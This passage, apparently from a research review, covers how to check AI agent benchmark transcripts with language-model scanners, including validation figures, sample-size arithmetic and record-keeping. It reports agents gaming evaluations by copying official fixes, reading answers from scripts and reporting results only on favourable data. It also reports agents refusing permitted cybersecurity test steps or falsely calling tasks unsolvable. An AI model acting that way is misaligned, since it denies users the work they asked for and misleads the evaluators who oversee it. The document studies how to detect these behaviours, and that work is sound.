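The third principle is to check the labels against human judgement. Researchers start with a general question, read examples and gradually turn the question into a rubric, a written set of conditions for each label. They then compare the resulting labels with people's labels on transcripts that were not used to write the rubric.

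Finally, researchers should compare the labels with the outcomes. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it did little to inflate the score. Suppose an agent succeeded in 20 of 100 runs with a tool failure and 50 of 100 without one. The ratio of the success rates is 0.4, but tool failures may not have caused the difference, because harder tasks may use more tools and so have more chances for one to fail.

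### From a question to a working scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the transcripts, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. They illustrate the steps with a scanner for refusals in cybersecurity tests, where models had scored lower than expected.

The researchers wanted to find out whether anything had made the scores invalid. They collected 1,247 complete transcripts from four models and removed empty and incomplete runs. This makes the data easier to search, but it could also remove the evidence if a model refused at once and ended the run. In low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A keyword search missed many of these cases, so they narrowed the question to whether refusals explained the failures and listed what would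 count as a direct or an indirect refusal.

The scanner, a language model, read whole transcripts because some agents refuse at first and then do the task. It sorted runs into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. The researchers tried it on ten transcripts, then on ten more. Sometimes the model continued the cybersecurity task instead of judging the transcript, so they clarified its role in the prompt.

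A researcher labelled 400 samples to validate the scanner, which reached an F1 score of 0.998 at detecting refusals and chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in describing this test, so it is unclear which model produced these figures. The remaining errors showed that the rubric did not cover agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so the researchers added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal. They then retested the scanner on the same samples. A new set would have been a better test, because they had just used the old one to revise the rubric.

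With a validated scanner, researchers can count refusals by model, check whether particular tasks provoke them, or repeat the affected runs. They need to validate the scanner again if they change the model it uses.

### Scanners tested on 742 transcripts

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues built scanners for four harder problems:

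- The agent can reach the answer without doing the task.
- A tool or another part of the environment fails.
- The agent could pass by guessing.
- The instructions don't make clear what form the answer should take.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a fault) to 3 (a fault that affects the result), and a score of 2 or more counted as a flag. People then reviewed 742 test transcripts on the same scale. Because faults were rare, the researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark for each fault, which gave them far more flagged transcripts than a random sample would. They weighted the results to correct for this.

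The table shows the number of faults that people confirmed, the weighted detection rates, and the precision when a flag from either model counts.

| Fault | Confirmed | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either model | Precision, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within reach | 62 | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
| Tool failure | 10 | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |
| Open to guessing | 19 | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
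| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |

Detection rates for a single model ranged from 17% to 93%. The 17% is based on only ten confirmed tool failures, so its confidence interval runs from 0% to 46%. Accepting a flag from either model found more faults, but for every type of fault except guessing, most of those flags were false.

Many false flags came from misunderstanding what a benchmark was meant to test. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software uninstalled, and GPT-5.4 often reported this as a tool failure. In tau2-bench, GPT-5.4 treated a customer's ordinary reply about an order as a leaked answer. Sonnet 4.6 had the same prompt and made neither mistake.

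The human labels may also be biased, because reviewers of the test transcripts could see the scanners' verdicts, which Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding. If the verdicts influenced the reviewers, the true detection rates are probably lower than those in the table.

Even so, the scanners found real faults in widely used benchmarks. One CORE-Bench task tells the agent to run three scripts and read a label from the resulting graph, but the agent found the label by opening the plotting script. Another task accepts "blue" as the colour of a line but rejects "light blue". In SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. Reviewers also confirmed unclear instructions in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and a Terminal-Bench task where guessing a digit at random would give the right answer one time in ten.

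### How many transcripts to read

Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts researchers need for three purposes. To conclude that a fault is rare, they need enough transcripts without one. If a share *p* of transcripts contain the fault and a reviewer notices a share *s* of the faults, the chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is

(1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

If 5% of transcripts contain a fault and a reviewer notices 80% of faults, the chance of missing every fault falls below 5% after about 75 transcripts. With a scanner that detects only half of the faults, it takes about 120. Both figures assume that the transcripts are independent and that people check any flags to rule out false alarms. The result applies only to the model that produced the transcripts, because another model may use a shortcut that this one never did.

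Estimating how common a fault is takes about 200 transcripts. If the true rate is below 10%, the estimate will usually be within five percentage points of it.

Estimating a scanner's detection rate takes the most work, because only transcripts with confirmed faults count towards it. With 100 such transcripts and a true rate of 85%, the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 78%. If one transcript in ten has the fault, people would have to read about 1,000 to find 100. Mohl and colleagues found at most 62 transcripts with any one fault, even with targeted sampling.

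### Who checks the checker?

A language model used as a scanner to check an evaluation can make mistakes, so it needs an evaluation of its own, and so might whatever evaluates it. Kirgis and colleagues raise this objection and reply that recognising a specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be good at reading transcripts. They also point out that researchers often learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from paying for more runs.

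The results so far support this reply for narrow questions. The refusal scanner was nearly perfect, while the tool-failure scanners did badly on a question that depends on what the benchmark's designers intended. Mohl and colleagues recommend splitting broad questions. Their guessing scanner had to judge both whether an answer was guessable and whether the agent had guessed, which seemed to confuse the models.

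Having people label a sample also ends the regress, although they too can disagree or overlook things. So does using cases where the answer is already known. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve scientific prediction models. In a pilot on 12 tasks, they found serious cheating on five, such as reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data. They then moved the scoring out of the agents' reach and had a separate model audit every run, which flagged none of the runs.

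An auditor might find no cheating simply because it never flags anything. But auditors from three model families had flagged every known case of cheating in the pilot, and people agreed with their verdicts on a sample of clean runs. Other models re-audited half of the runs and also found no cheating. These checks make the result much more credible, though the known cases were severe and the same auditors might miss subtler cheating.

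### What transcripts leave out

A transcript can look normal even when the grader is broken. In Chen's example, the agents' messages and actions contained no sign that the harness was comparing the correct solution with itself. Known-answer tests can find such errors, which researchers usually can't detect by reading transcripts.

An opportunity to cheat may also leave no trace in the transcript. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave agents access to the correct solution, many did the task honestly anyway, and some of those failed it. Labelling all these transcripts as faulty would make a scanner look worse than it is, because they often contained nothing to find. Instructing the agent to reveal its access made the fault easy to detect but unrealistic.

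A log that the agent can alter is weak evidence, so *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) keeps its log where the agent can neither read nor write to it.

Different checks find different problems. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks whether a pass was earned, whether a failure was justified, whether the agent described its work truthfully and whether the score stays the same across repeated runs. On its main benchmark, between a third and a half of the problem tasks were flagged by just one of the four checks, and only 22.6% of passes satisfied all four. The other passes weren't necessarily false, since an agent that honestly succeeds half the time would fail the stability check. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes satisfied all four checks, and instability was the main reason the rest did not.

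### Records for another team

To repeat an analysis, another team needs more than the final scores. *Rollout Cards* (2026) points out that two published scores can differ because they cover different runs, use different parts of the same records or apply different scoring rules. Researchers should therefore publish all three choices. The table lists these choices together with the records that earlier pipeline stages produce.

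| What to keep | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every run started, with exclusions and reasons | Recalculate rates under other exclusion rules |
| Prompts, budgets, and versions of models and software | Repeat the runs as closely as possible |
| Actions, tool results, screenshots, times and changes to the environment | Label the runs again |
| The monitor's full input and reply for each score | Try other thresholds and look for missing text |
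| Each label, its rubric, and who or what assigned it | Check the labels independently |
| The grader's code, input and decision, and the final state | Grade the runs again |
| The original plan and any changes to it | Tell planned comparisons from later ones |
| The code for every reported number | Find errors in the calculation |

Each record in *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect agents' failures, includes how its label was produced. Screenshots can matter just as much, since the model judges in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found only about half as many runs wrongly marked as failures when the screenshots were removed.

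Chen's published package has most of these records. It keeps the original and corrected labels side by side, logs every departure from the plan, and recalculates nearly all of the reported statistics without calling a model. If a source file is missing, the software reports it as missing rather than verified. Other researchers can check the analysis even after a company has withdrawn the models, but they can't reproduce the runs.

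Some records contain private data, trade secrets or test answers that future models might learn. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the full transcripts. Removing details can, however, limit what others are able to check. For example, Chen's published transcripts replace the simulated customers' messages with a placeholder, so readers can recalculate the success rates but can't judge whether the customers followed their instructions.
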